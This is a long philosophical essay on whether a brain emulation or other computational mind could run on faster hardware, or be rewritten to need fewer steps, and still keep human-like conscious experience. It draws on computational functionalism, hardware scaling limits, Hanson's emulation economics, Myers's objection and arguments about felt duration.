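# Whether a Computational Mind Could Be Sped Up or Optimised Without Losing Human-Like Experience

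## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Many philosophers and scientists think of the human mind as a computation that the brain carries out. If they are right, a computer could carry out the same computation, and someone would eventually want it to run faster or cost less. There are two ways to do this with any program. The owner can move it to faster hardware, which runs the same steps in less time, or a programmer can rewrite it to reach the same results in fewer steps.

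A computational mind could almost certainly run faster on quicker hardware, since only the pace of the computation would change. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that models of digital computation include the number of steps but not how long each step takes. They note that some philosophers disagree and make correct timing part of what certain computations are, but they treat this as an amendment to the computational view of mind and not a reason to drop it. It is much less clear that a programmer could cut the number of steps and preserve human-like experience, because the new program would reach its answers differently and the experience may have depended on something it no longer does.

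### The premise, and who accepts it

The experience in question is phenomenal consciousness. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, as when it feels pain or sees red. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, defines it by example. The sting of a pinched hand and a tune hummed silently are both conscious in this sense. His examples of what is not conscious include the visual processing that extracts an object's shape from light on the retina, and a person's knowledge that pomegranates are red when they aren't thinking about pomegranates. The philosopher Ned Block used the term access consciousness for a different sense of the word, in which a state is conscious when the system can use its information for reasoning, report and action. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, allow that AI systems may already have some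 access consciousness. A mind rewritten for efficiency would presumably keep much of it too, since otherwise its answers would go wrong. The doubt is whether it would also keep phenomenal consciousness.

Computational functionalism is the view that a system's computational organisation determines whether it is conscious and what it experiences. Its material matters only to the extent that it can carry out the computation. *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness*, an essay against the view, argues that if running the same program twice could produce two different experiences, experience must also depend on something besides the program, such as the hardware, and that accepting this means retreating to a weaker claim.

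The word "computational" also matters. Functionalists in general hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role among causes and effects. *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism* describes a modest version, bare functionalism, on which the effects may have to be physical. For example, a computer model of an oven can't cook a turkey, and a bare functionalist can require that an oven be able to cook one. Someone who wants the physical effects to match could presumably want their timing to match too, but a computational functionalist has much less reason to require this.

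Chandaria and colleagues divide the case for computational functionalism into three contestable claims: a computer can in principle compute what the brain does, it can do so on hardware that somebody could actually build, and the simulation preserves whatever organisation mental states depend on. Even if all three hold for a first, faithful copy of a brain, every change a programmer makes to the copy raises the question of whether the third still holds.

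Such a copy is a brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular brain's workings in enough detail to behave as that brain would. People also call it an upload when it continues someone's life. Chalmers (2014) describes two ways to make one, gradually replacing parts of the brain or scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. In his account of scanning, the engineers then enhance the processes they have loaded. It is hard to say how much detail is enough. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, describe an emulation as mimicking a brain's internal causal dynamics "at a relevant level of grain". Grain means the level of detail at which one compares two systems (molecule, neuron, brain region, whole person), and their description doesn't specify which level is relevant.

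Support for the premise depends on who is asked. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle (the mean was 86.4%). For brain simulations the median was 88% and the mean 81.3%, compared with a median of 70% for machine-learning systems such as language models. One respondent said they judged systems by their similarity to structures already known to have a mental life, which favours emulations. If others did the same, their confidence may not apply to an emulation that a programmer has since made less like a brain.

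Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. They also cite a 2020 survey in which functionalism was the most popular view of consciousness among philosophers of mind, with 36.21% accepting or leaning towards it. The share for computational functionalism, which is one kind of functionalism, can hardly be larger. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) calls computational functionalism mainstream in the philosophy of mind but not the consensus, which seems about right.

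### Three levels of description

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described at three levels: the function it computes, the algorithm it uses to compute that function, and the physical implementation that runs the algorithm. Marr called the first level "computational", which can be confusing because most computational functionalists are talking about the algorithm.

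Sorting a list is the usual illustration. Bubble sort and merge sort can both put the list 4, 3, 2, 1 in order. Bubble sort compares neighbours, swaps any pair that is out of order, and keeps passing along the list until nothing is left to swap. It needs six comparisons here, and its intermediate lists include 3, 2, 1, 4 and later 2, 1, 3, 4. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half, and then joins the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. It needs four comparisons, and midway it has the halves 3, 4 and 1, 2, an arrangement that bubble sort never produces. Both return 1, 2, 3, 4, so they compute the same function with different algorithms. The implementation can vary independently of both function and algorithm. Chandaria and colleagues mention Python code on a MacBook, C++ on a PC, and a person shuffling index cards.

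The saving in comparisons grows with the length of the list. For a thousand numbers in the worst order, bubble sort makes 499,500 comparisons and merge sort fewer than 9,000. If only comparisons took time, bubble sort on a machine about 55 times as fast would finish at about the same time as merge sort on the slower machine. An observer who timed the sorting but saw only the lists going in and coming out could not tell whether the speed came from a faster computer or a better program. This doesn't matter for sorting lists, but for a mind it might be the difference between a person thinking quickly and something else that gives the person's answers.

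An implementation determines its algorithm, and an algorithm determines its function, but many algorithms can compute the same function, and many machines can run the same algorithm. Chandaria and colleagues use this hierarchy to define the critical level for consciousness as the coarsest description that keeps every detail on which experience depends. Two systems that match at that level have the same experience. A rewrite therefore preserves experience if it changes only details below the critical level, and nobody can show that it does so without a view about where that level lies.

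### Two readings of computational functionalism

Computational functionalists disagree about which level of computation matters for having a mind. Campero and colleagues distinguish two views. On the function-level view, which they trace to Alan Turing, a system has a mind if it can compute the right functions. On the algorithm-level view, which they attribute to David Chalmers, Gualtiero Piccinini and others, it also matters how the system computes them.

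If only the function matters, any rewrite that preserves the function also preserves the mind, however many steps it removes. Pelczar defends a position of this kind in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holding that a system with the same input-output properties as a human brain has the same experiences, as a matter of natural law, whatever happens in between. Pelczar takes the inputs and outputs to be those at the brain's own sensory and motor neurons, which makes the view a little stricter than behaviourism, which requires only the same bodily dispositions to behave.

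Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, show that defining functional states by inputs and outputs alone gives very different systems the same structure. Let *w* be any sequence of future inputs, and let *b*ₓ(*w*) be the output a system gives after receiving *w* if it starts in the internal state *x*. Two states *x* and *y* count as the same functional state when *b*ₓ(*w*) = *b*ᵧ(*w*) for every possible *w*. Two whole systems are input-output equivalent when they give the same outputs for every possible history of inputs, including histories that never occur. When all the states that count as the same are merged, any two input-output equivalent systems have the same structure. A network with feedback loops then has the same structure as a copy with its loops unrolled into a one-way chain, and as a lookup table, which is a stored list that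 pairs each possible input history with its output.

Kanai and Ma proposed the definition in earlier work and now think it doesn't capture everything consciousness needs. They want the comparison to also cover how each internal part of the system would respond if another part were interfered with. That seems reasonable, but the difficulty then becomes deciding which parts and which interferences count, which requires a theory of consciousness.

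Chandaria and colleagues regard the algorithmic reading as the conventional one and attribute the claim that input and output suffice to behaviourism. The algorithmic reading leaves the harder question open, partly because nobody has settled when two algorithms are the same. For example, one extra line can make bubble sort stop as soon as a complete pass makes no swaps. On a list of four numbers already in order, the plain version makes six comparisons and the amended one makes three. A programmer would probably still call the amended version bubble sort, but under a definition that requires identical steps, it is a different algorithm. Campero and colleagues report a deeper disagreement about which algorithm a physical system runs. Hilary Putnam and John Searle held that this depends on the observer, while Chalmers and Piccinini look for the answer in the system's causes and mechanisms.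 Percy (2024) also finds that some choices remain arbitrary once the physical facts are settled, such as what the input and output states refer to.

Under a strict algorithmic reading, any change to an algorithm's steps would put the mind at risk. Hardly anyone would say this about skipping a redundant comparison, so defenders of the reading need to explain which changes leave the mind intact. Most of the argument about optimised minds is about which changes those are.

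### What might survive a rewrite

The question "Would it still be conscious?" covers several possibilities. After a rewrite, the mind might have the same experience as before, a different experience, or no experience despite still behaving intelligently. A different experience might be close to the old one or unrecognisable to a human being. Human-like experience can survive some change, so an upload whose pains had become slightly duller would be a partial success, but one that complained of pain without feeling any would not.

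Pelczar's statement of what he calls mainstream functionalism allows all of these. On that view, systems with identical organisation, down to neuron-level processing across the whole brain, have identical mental properties, and systems with similar organisation have similar ones. Yet a system could have exactly the same input-output properties as one with a mind and still be mindless. So small changes should make small differences, and enough changes could leave no mind, but the statement does not specify at what point the mind would be lost.

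Asking the upload would not help, because a rewrite that preserves every output preserves the sentence "my knee hurts" whether or not anything hurts. Schwitzgebel's comparison with animal mimicry applies here. A gopher snake shakes its tail in dry brush because the sound resembles a rattlesnake's, so the sound is poor evidence of venom. A programmer who tests each rewrite only against the old outputs is likewise selecting for resemblance. As Schwitzgebel rightly concludes, the mimicry argument removes a reason to believe in the experience but does not provide a reason to deny it.

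We can rank the possible changes by how much of the old system they keep, from nearly everything to only its behaviour.

1. The same steps, faster. Every operation happens in the old order, each in a fixed fraction of its former time. This is a linear speed-up.
2. The same organisation at the neuron's grain. Each simulated neuron responds to the others exactly as it did, but the code that works out its response may be new. A short formula might stand in for a long simulation of the cell's chemistry.
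3. The same organisation at a coarser grain. Brain regions, say, keep their dealings with one another, while the workings inside a region may change completely.
4. The same input-output behaviour only. Everything between the incoming and the outgoing signals is open to change.

Everything below the first rung is algorithmic optimisation: the steps themselves change so that the same results take less time, memory or energy. The further down a programmer goes, the more room there is to save, and the fewer views of consciousness still promise that the experience comes through. Mainstream functionalism gives its guarantee at the neuron's grain, and the best-known argument for it imagines artificial parts taking the place of neurons one by one. Pelczar's guarantee reaches to the bottom. (Integrated information theory, which ties experience to the physical causal structure of the machine, gives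 none even at the top.)

Scientific theories of consciousness start to disagree about particular rewrites at the coarser grain. Global workspace theory ties consciousness to specialised modules competing to have their contents broadcast to all the others. On that theory, a programmer could perhaps replace the inside of every module without losing any experience, provided the competition and the broadcast stayed. According to recurrent processing theory, visual experience depends on feedback from higher to lower visual areas, so a rewrite that treated the visual system as a single module and dropped its internal feedback could end visual experience while the rest of the brain worked as before.

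Chandaria and colleagues observe that one can always add another level of description between two others, so "neuron" and "region" are not the only options. They add that researchers have calibrated the existing theories almost entirely on humans and other mammals, in which the features that matter for experience nearly always occur alongside those that merely come with having a mammal's brain. An optimiser would separate these features for the first time.

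## A brain emulation moved to a faster computer

Suppose engineers have a working emulation of someone's brain and move it, unchanged, to a computer that runs every step in a thousandth of the time. The argument that its experience survives the move is short:

1. What a system experiences depends only on the computation it carries out.
2. The faster computer takes the emulation through the same states in the same order, which makes it the same computation.
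3. So the emulation has the same experience on the faster computer.

The argument depends mostly on its first premise, computational functionalism. Anyone who thinks that experience needs physical processes lasting a certain number of milliseconds will reject it, and no benchmark could settle that dispute. Philosophers who make timing part of the computation itself would reject the second premise instead. That premise is mostly a matter of engineering, and we can say exactly what it requires.

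Let *s*ₙ be the complete state of the emulation after *n* steps, and let *i*ₙ be the input it then receives from the eyes, ears and rest of the body. The program is a fixed rule *F* that produces the next state: *s*ₙ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₙ, *i*ₙ). If two computers start in the same state and receive the same inputs at the same steps, they will be in the same state after every step. The rule doesn't depend on how long a step takes by an outside clock. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, most brain simulators update every neuron once per 0.1 milliseconds of model time, which is the time that passes in the simulated brain. A computer that keeps pace with a living brain runs 10,000 such steps a second, and one that is a thousand times faster runs ten million, but the voltage of a simulated neuron leaks away by the same amount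 per step on both.

"The same order" has to mean the order of events in the simulated brain, because the computer's own events can happen in a different order. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that simulates a network the size of a human brain on a Chinese supercomputer. A spike in a real brain takes time to reach its targets, and this delay lets the program send the corresponding message between processors early, whenever the computer's network has room. The program then holds the message until the step when the spike is due. The simulated neurons still receive each spike at the correct step, so a computational functionalist has no reason to object.

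The requirement that the emulation receive the same inputs at the same steps is harder to meet, because the real world, unlike a simulated one, can't be sped up along with the brain.

### How much room there is

Nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, while electronic circuits carry them at about half the speed of light, or 150 million metres per second. In *The Age of Em*, a book about a future economy of brain emulations, the economist Robin Hanson uses this comparison to estimate how fast an emulation could run if signal delays were the only limit. Electronic signals are 1.25 million times faster than signals in the fastest fibres and 300 million times faster than those in the slowest. The lower figure applies to a linear speed-up, because every delay has to shrink by the same factor and delays in the fastest fibres can shrink the least.

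The estimate also assumes that the electronic signals travel no further than the nerve signals did. A fast fibre carries a signal across 15 centimetres of brain in 1.25 milliseconds. If the emulation fills a machine hall 100 metres across, a signal at half the speed of light crosses it in about 0.67 microseconds, only about 1,900 times faster than the signal crosses the brain. Real networks add further delays. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, review a decade of attempts to simulate one small patch of cortex quickly. They point out that at 100 times real time, a step that simulates 0.1 milliseconds has to finish within one microsecond, whereas an older network link between computers takes five microseconds to deliver a message and a modern one takes about half a microsecond.

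Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed over a wide range, probably at least a factor of a million above and below human speed, because a brain does so much in parallel. One processor might simulate a thousand neurons in turn. With twice as many processors, each simulates half as many neurons, and the emulation runs twice as fast. The hardware costs twice as much per outside hour, but the emulation lives through twice as much model time, so an hour of its life costs the same as before. Once the neurons are spread as thinly as they can be across processors, or signal delays start to dominate, cost rises faster than speed. Hanson calls the highest speed before that happens the "top cheap" speed. On The Jim Rutt Show, a podcast, he gave roughly 1,000 times human speed as his best estimate of how fast emulations would run.

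Cost also stops being proportional to speed for very slow emulations, because of memory. As AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains, an emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. If computing costs 99 units an hour at human speed and memory costs 1, halving the speed cuts the total from 100 to 50.5. At a thousandth of human speed the total is about 1.1, nearly all of it for memory, and halving the speed again saves less than 5%.

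### More processors are not the same as faster ones

Hanson's doubling argument works only for the part of a job that can run in parallel. If that part is a fraction *p* of the work and the rest must run in sequence, Amdahl's law gives the speedup on *N* processors as 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*).

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, with 99 hours of work that can be split among processors and one hour that must be done in sequence. A thousand processors would finish the shared part in about six minutes, but the sequential part would still take an hour, so the whole job would run about 91 times as fast. Even a million processors would not make it more than 100 times as fast. A single processor a thousand times as fast would also shorten the sequential part, finishing the whole job in six minutes.

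Brain simulations have sequential parts of this kind. Senk and colleagues give the example of a program for graphics processors that has to launch four routines, one after another, in every step. Each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so the four take at least ten microseconds for every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. The program therefore can't run more than about ten times faster than real time, however many neurons the chip can handle at once.

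Communication also reduces the gain as processors multiply. When Feng and colleagues simulated half a brain on 9,216 of the supercomputer's nodes instead of 2,304, they got 93% of the ideal fourfold gain. Doubling the nodes to 18,432 gave 71% of the ideal eightfold gain, so the last doubling made the simulation only about 1.5 times faster. Computing no longer took long enough to cover the time spent on messages. The whole-brain simulation still scaled well on that many nodes, reaching 94% of the ideal gain when they quadrupled the nodes, because each node had more to compute.

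Heat might be the harder limit. A simulator's efficiency is measured as the energy it uses each time a spike arrives at a synapse. Senk and colleagues report 12 nanojoules for BrainScaleS, a system in which every neuron has its own analogue circuit, and 19 to 760 femtojoules for the brain. BrainScaleS uses between about 16,000 and 630,000 times as much. At 12 nanojoules, a human-sized network with 100 trillion synapses and one spike per neuron per second would draw 1.2 megawatts running in real time, compared with about 20 watts for a living brain.

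A thousandfold speed-up would raise those 1.2 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If faster circuits were as efficient, an hour of model time would use the same energy as before, but the cooling system would have to remove that hour's heat in 3.6 seconds. With hardware as efficient as the brain, the sped-up emulation would need only about 20 kilowatts. Hanson's claim that cost rises in proportion to speed therefore seems to depend on large improvements in efficiency, at least near the upper end of his range.

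### Present simulations compared with real time

Computers can already simulate small networks of neurons faster than real time. Senk and colleagues track simulations of a patch of cortex that lies under one square millimetre of brain surface and has about 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. In 2014 a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second of the patch's activity. By 2023 a cluster of 35 programmable chips ran it 20 times faster than real time. BrainScaleS is built to run 10,000 times faster than biology, though so far only a scaled-down version of the network fits on it. *NeuroRing* (2026) cites a single chip that runs the full patch about 1.3 times faster than real time, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes fitting a 166,700-neuron map of a fruit fly's nervous system onto a single chip.

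These are not quite clean examples of linear speed-up, because researchers accept a run if its spike statistics agree with reference data and don't require each neuron to pass through the same states. Senk and colleagues note that the correlation measures used for this check come out identical even if every synapse in a group has the group's average strength. A faster version could therefore pass even if the second premise of the argument were false. Matching the statistics is often good enough for studying cortex, but averaging synaptic strengths would be a serious change for a person whose memories lie in the strengths of particular synapses, and it would belong with algorithmic optimisation.

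Simulations of human-sized networks are much slower. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors. It ran between 65 and 118.8 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. An earlier simulation of the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower than real time on 82,944 nodes. The first simulation would have to run at least 65,000 times faster to reach a thousand times human speed.

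Neither simulation is an emulation of a particular person. Nobody has a map of all the synapses in a human brain, so both teams generated the connections from statistics, and both used very simple model neurons. Feng and colleagues' larger network, with 100 trillion synapses, has random connections, and its synapses never change, so it can't learn. Both simplifications make it easier to run, because the program can regenerate each synapse from a random seed whenever a spike arrives instead of storing it. In their tests, this method and a compressed index together cut memory use to 21.8% of the baseline. An emulation of a particular person could hardly use this method, because that person's synapses did not come from a random seed.

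The computing power a real emulation would need is very uncertain. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 roadmap's range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second, depending on how much biological detail matters. The supercomputer El Capitan can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸, which is enough raw arithmetic to run an emulation at about 1,700 times human speed if the lowest figure is right, but more than 500 billion times too slow for real time if the highest is. Nobody can say how fast an emulation could run without first settling how much detail is needed to preserve the mind.

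Zanichelli and colleagues identify memory and the links between chips, rather than processing power, as the main hardware bottlenecks for emulating mammal-sized brains. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of a leading supercomputer of 2004 but only 540 times the memory. The project's summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), identifies a shortage of experimental data as a greater constraint on the field than hardware or algorithms. A human brain simulation is probably a few decades away, according to the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation*.

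### Life at a thousand times human speed

At Hanson's 1,000-fold speed, one second outside corresponds to 1,000 seconds of model time, or nearly 17 minutes, and one day outside to about two years and nine months. If the emulation watches the street through an ordinary camera that takes 60 pictures a second, it gets a new picture about every 17 seconds of model time.

An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would find conversation with people very awkward. A ten-word question that takes about four seconds to say would last about 67 minutes for the emulation. It could not follow the words by ear, because a voice that vibrates 200 times a second would reach its simulated ears as one vibration every five seconds. To hear an ordinary voice, it would need a recorder to collect the whole question and then play it back a thousand times faster.

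The person talking to the emulation notices almost nothing odd, except that its answers come very quickly and are perhaps unusually well considered. The emulation can speak its reply in four milliseconds, so a loudspeaker has to slow it down. If the emulation prefers to sleep on the question for eight hours, the person waits 29 seconds. For the emulation, the conversation is like exchanging letters, and it needs something else to do while it waits for each reply, and probably someone else to talk to.

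Other emulations running at the same speed could keep it company if they were close by. Hanson observes that emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality as long as signal delays are shorter than their reaction times. At this speed, a human reaction time of a fifth of a second becomes a fifth of a millisecond, long enough for a signal at half the speed of light to travel 15 kilometres and back. Two such emulations in London and New York could not hold a normal conversation.

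### Myers's objection

The biologist PZ Myers (2012), in *and everyone gets a robot pony*, objected to the idea of speeding up a brain. He was answering a passage which argued that software minds could think faster by moving to faster hardware. Myers asked how anyone could increase the speed without disrupting the interactions between the brain's parts. Signals travel differently in different axons, neurons tire, synapses strengthen according to the timing of spikes, and some cells respond to small differences in when their inputs arrive, so no single adjustment would speed up all of these processes.

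If an engineer made the axons of a living brain a thousand times faster and left everything else alone, Myers would clearly be right. Signals that used to arrive together would no longer do so, and synapses that strengthen when one spike precedes another by tens of milliseconds would learn the wrong things. But an emulation on a faster computer is different because, as Andrew G. replied in a comment on the post, the interactions between the parts are also in the simulation, so they speed up with it. If a cell fires only when two inputs arrive within a millisecond of each other, and one arrives at step 50 and the other at step 58, 0.8 milliseconds later in model time, the cell fires. On a computer a thousand times faster, the inputs are still eight steps apart, and the cell still fires. Andrew G. added that letting a simulation run as fast as it can is easier than holding it to real time.

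Myers then raised another form of the objection. A brain interacts with hormones, the rest of the body and its surroundings, so unless someone also builds a sped-up model of those, the emulation will run very fast in a "sensory deprivation tank". Zanichelli and colleagues take this concern seriously, citing the deficits that follow when people lose sensation or movement and the constant influence of the body's chemistry on mood and drives. They also report the counterargument that people can lose limbs or have an artificial cochlea and keep their memories and personality, which suggests that an adequate body might be enough, even if it isn't an exact copy.

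Andrew G. answered that a computer able to simulate a brain could also simulate a body and a room. The body has fewer connections than the brain, and classical mechanics is enough to simulate the surroundings unless the emulation wants to do experiments in a physics laboratory. This seems right about the computing but perhaps too confident about the biology. Most current models leave out neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond, and nobody knows how much of it a faithful emulation needs. That is a reason to doubt that the first emulation will work, at any speed. But if it works at normal speed with its body and surroundings simulated too, Myers's objection gives no reason to expect trouble at a higher speed.

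The objection still has some force when the emulation has to deal with the real world. Inputs then arrive at different steps than they would at normal speed, so the emulation goes through different states and has different experiences. But it still follows the rule *F*, which supported experience before, so the premises give no reason to think that consciousness has gone. The emulation is more like a person whose surroundings have almost stopped. That could still be very bad for it if long stretches of sameness harm an emulated mind as they can harm a human one.

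Physical skills would suffer even in a rich environment. Someone who reaches for a cup feels the arm begin to move within a fraction of a second and corrects the movement as it goes. An emulation running 1,000 times faster and controlling a human-sized robot might wait what felt like minutes for the same feedback, and its practised reflexes would be useless. Another commenter, Marcus Ranum, had met the problem in ordinary software while helping to move an operating system to faster hardware in the 1980s. Parts of the system relied on a disk being ready after a certain number of ticks, and they could miss the signal because the disk had not sped up with the processor.

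Hanson's solution is to give the emulation a smaller body. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would find it natural to control a body about a millimetre tall, because limbs that small can move correspondingly fast. However, gravity would seem weaker to it and wind stronger. A person who falls from their own height hits the ground in about 0.6 seconds. A body 1.7 millimetres tall would take about 0.019 seconds to do the same, which is 19 seconds of the emulation's time. The emulation would have to relearn walking, pouring and throwing.

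The emulation could also slow down to talk to someone or use a human-sized body, since its speed depends only on how much hardware its owner pays for. This would restore the original match in speed between brain, body and surroundings, but the emulation would have no more time to think during a conversation than anyone else in it.

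## One life simulated at several speeds

A sped-up emulation that interacts with the outside world gets different inputs than it would at normal speed, so its experience would change even if speed itself made no difference. *Welfare and Felt Duration*, a 2025 philosophy paper by Mogensen, describes a case without this complication. Tiny probes record everything that happens in the nervous system of a woman, Simone, from birth to death, down to the molecular level. Engineers then use the recording to simulate her whole neural life several times, on hardware with different clock speeds. Each simulation carries out exactly the same computations, but one finishes in less than an hour and another takes decades.

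Mogensen grants for the sake of argument that the simulations are conscious. We can then ask whether the fast life feels the same as the slow one and whether it contains as much experience. These questions are easy to confuse, because two lives that feel exactly the same seem to contain the same amount of experience. Mogensen accepts that the lives feel the same, but argues that nobody has given a good reason to think they contain equal amounts of pleasure and pain.

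If Simone lived for 80 years and clock time is the right measure, a simulation lasting one hour contains about one 700,000th of the pleasure and pain in her original life. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011), an online discussion, opens with a passage in which Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky raise the same problem for uploads. Suppose a court sentences an upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain to four years in prison. The upload would experience 4,000 years if the sentence were measured by the clock, but would be released after about 35 hours if it were measured in subjective time. They also ask whether a fast AI in pain should get help before a human in pain, since it experiences more subjective time while it waits.

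### Whether the lives feel the same

Simone's copy could not tell from anything in its one-hour life that it was running fast, and its life would not seem to rush by or drag. Where the original Simone watched the second hand of a clock, the copy sees the hand move at the usual rate, because its thoughts and perceptions have sped up together.

*The Subject in Subjective Time*, a master's thesis that replies to Mogensen, argues that experience has to keep pace with computation. If all of a person's mental functions slowed down while her experience carried on at its old rate, she would experience a conversation before it had taken place. If her functions sped up and her experience did not, she would answer questions that she had not yet experienced hearing. The argument assumes that experience goes along with the functions that produce a person's reactions, which a computational functionalist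 already accepts.

### The argument from indistinguishability

One reason to think the lives contain equal amounts of experience is that Simone's copies could never tell them apart. Mogensen points out that this argument must be stated carefully. A minute of pain with false memories of five earlier minutes of pain might be impossible to distinguish, while it lasts, from the final minute of a six-minute pain, but it is clearly not as bad as the whole six minutes. We therefore have to compare the two experiences at every moment, which requires deciding which moment of one corresponds to which moment of the other.

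If we match the lives by the clock, they are easy to tell apart. Ten minutes in, the original Simone is a newborn and the copy in the one-hour simulation is 13 years old. If we match them by the events in Simone's life, they are indistinguishable, but Mogensen objects that matching them this way already assumes that subjective time is what counts.

A defender could avoid choosing by saying that two experiences are equal if there is any way of matching their moments so that the subject can't tell them apart. Mogensen answers with a very simple mind that feels a steady pain and remembers nothing beyond the last few milliseconds. In one case it exists for one second and in another for two. If each time *t* in the first case is matched with 2*t* in the second, the mind could never tell which case it was in. The defender would then have to count the two experiences as equal, though two seconds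 of the pain are surely worse than one.

This seems to refute the principle that indistinguishable experiences are equal in amount, but it doesn't show that pace matters. The simple mind runs at the same speed in both cases, so it does twice as much computing in the longer one. Someone who measures experience by the amount of computation would also say the longer pain is worse, and could still hold that Simone's fast and slow lives contain the same amount of experience.

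### The argument from identical computations

The other reason is based directly on the computation. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, goes through a sequence of configurations, each of which follows from the one before, and its description doesn't include how long any of them lasts. If a mind is a computation of this kind, the argument goes, its running time can't affect the mind or how good or bad its life feels.

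Mogensen thinks this argument draws a conclusion about minds from the fact that a model leaves out time. A list of the stations on a railway line also leaves out how long the journey takes, but passengers can't infer from it that the length of the journey doesn't matter. Experience unfolds in time, so a model without time is probably an incomplete account of experience.

That is a fair objection to the argument, but the conclusion could still be true, because what a model leaves out may not affect how much experience there is. Computational functionalists hold that the computation determines what a system experiences, but they still have to decide whether that includes how much it experiences. If it does, their view implies that Simone's lives contain equal amounts of experience, and Mogensen's doubts become doubts about the view itself.

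Some people who think the lives are equal don't rely on computation. They imagine two otherwise identical brains that go through the same physical events, but in one of them signals travel twice as fast and neurons fire twice as often. It seems natural to say that the faster brain has as much experience in half an hour as the slower one has in an hour. One could repeat Mogensen's objection and say that a list of physical events is also incomplete without their durations. But the judgement may not come from such a list, since many people find it hard to see what the faster brain would be missing.

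No known method would make every process in a brain run twice as fast. The nearest thing in physics is the slowing of time for a fast-moving traveller. At 87% of the speed of light, a headache that lasts an hour by the traveller's watch lasts two hours by clocks on Earth. This example can't settle the dispute, because Mogensen measures a pain's duration by the clock the sufferer carries, so both sides would count the headache as one hour long.

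### What it could mean for time to feel longer

People who say that subjective time is what counts need to explain what subjective time is. It can't be a belief about how much time has passed, because someone who is in pain for six minutes and thinks it was five is no better off for the mistake. Mogensen therefore separates judged duration, which is this kind of belief, from felt duration, and looks at two theories of felt duration.

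The philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips explain how long an experience feels by the speed of thought relative to the speed of events. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. On their account, danger speeds up thought, so outside events seem slow. In one study, most people interviewed about such emergencies reported faster thoughts. An emulation running a thousand times faster than a human brain would notice the same mismatch on a much larger scale when it looked out at a street. Simone's copies would not notice a mismatch, because the events they perceive speed up with their thoughts, so on this theory all of the lives feel equally long.

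Mogensen doubts that felt duration in this sense matters. A pain doesn't seem to get worse merely because one's thoughts move faster relative to the traffic. Racing thoughts might make someone dread the pain or attend to it more, but then the pain is worse because it is more intense. The theory also lacks a unit for the amount of thought. Mogensen compares measuring it across very different minds to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe. This problem doesn't arise for Simone's copies, since they all have exactly the same thoughts.

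*The Subject in Subjective Time* defends the speed of thought as a measure. It argues that wellbeing is valuable only insofar as it is valuable to a subject, and that changing the subjective rate changes how much wellbeing happens to a given amount of subject. The thesis discusses Mogensen's reply that people are their feelings, so there is no separate subject for the feelings to happen to.

The other theory is that experience comes in separate frames, as a film does. Carla Merino-Rajme has defended a version in which people experience each frame as one unit of time, so an event feels longer if it takes up more frames. This would also make Simone's lives feel equally long, because the fast simulation goes through the same frames as the slow one, only more quickly. The theory would also be useful for comparing humans with other animals, if some animals have more frames per second. But the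 theory depends on whether experience really comes in frames.

### The evidence for perceptual frames

People sometimes see a spinning disc turn backwards in steady light, as wheels do in films. In a film this happens because the camera takes separate pictures, so perhaps vision does something similar. *Feature integration within discrete time windows* (Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog, 2019) provides more detailed evidence from a series of experiments. Participants saw a vertical line and then pairs of lines on either side of it, each pair further out than the last, which looked like two streams moving apart. Each line appeared for 20 milliseconds.

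The experimenters sometimes shifted the lower half of the central line slightly to the left or right. The later lines masked the central line, so participants didn't see it, but those later lines looked shifted even though they were straight. If a later line had a shift in the opposite direction, the two shifts cancelled out. None of the ten participants could report the first shift on its own when the second came 290 milliseconds later, even when the experimenters told them to try. About half still couldn't when the delay was 450 milliseconds.

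This might only show that vision blurs together events close in time, so the experimenters also tested three shifts, at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two cancelled, but participants could report the third, although it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. When the central line was straight, leaving only the shifts at 330 and 490 milliseconds, participants could report both. A continuously moving window should have combined the two shifts closest together. The results fit better with a fixed window that opens when the display starts and closes after about 450 milliseconds.

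The samples were small, with nine people analysed in the three-shift test and eight in the test with a straight central line. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues also say it is unclear when such windows open in ordinary life, where there is no obvious start to the display. In *Processing load, and not stimulus evidence, determines the duration of unconscious visual feature integration*, Vogelsang, Drissi-Daoudi and Herzog (2023) showed 15 people the lines in quicker succession. The window still lasted about the same time, rather than closing after the same number of lines. In a separate test with 11 people, it lasted longer when the display had more shifts to process. So the window's length seems to depend on the brain's own processes, which an emulation would speed up along with everything else. At a thousand times human speed, a 450-millisecond window would last 0.45 milliseconds.

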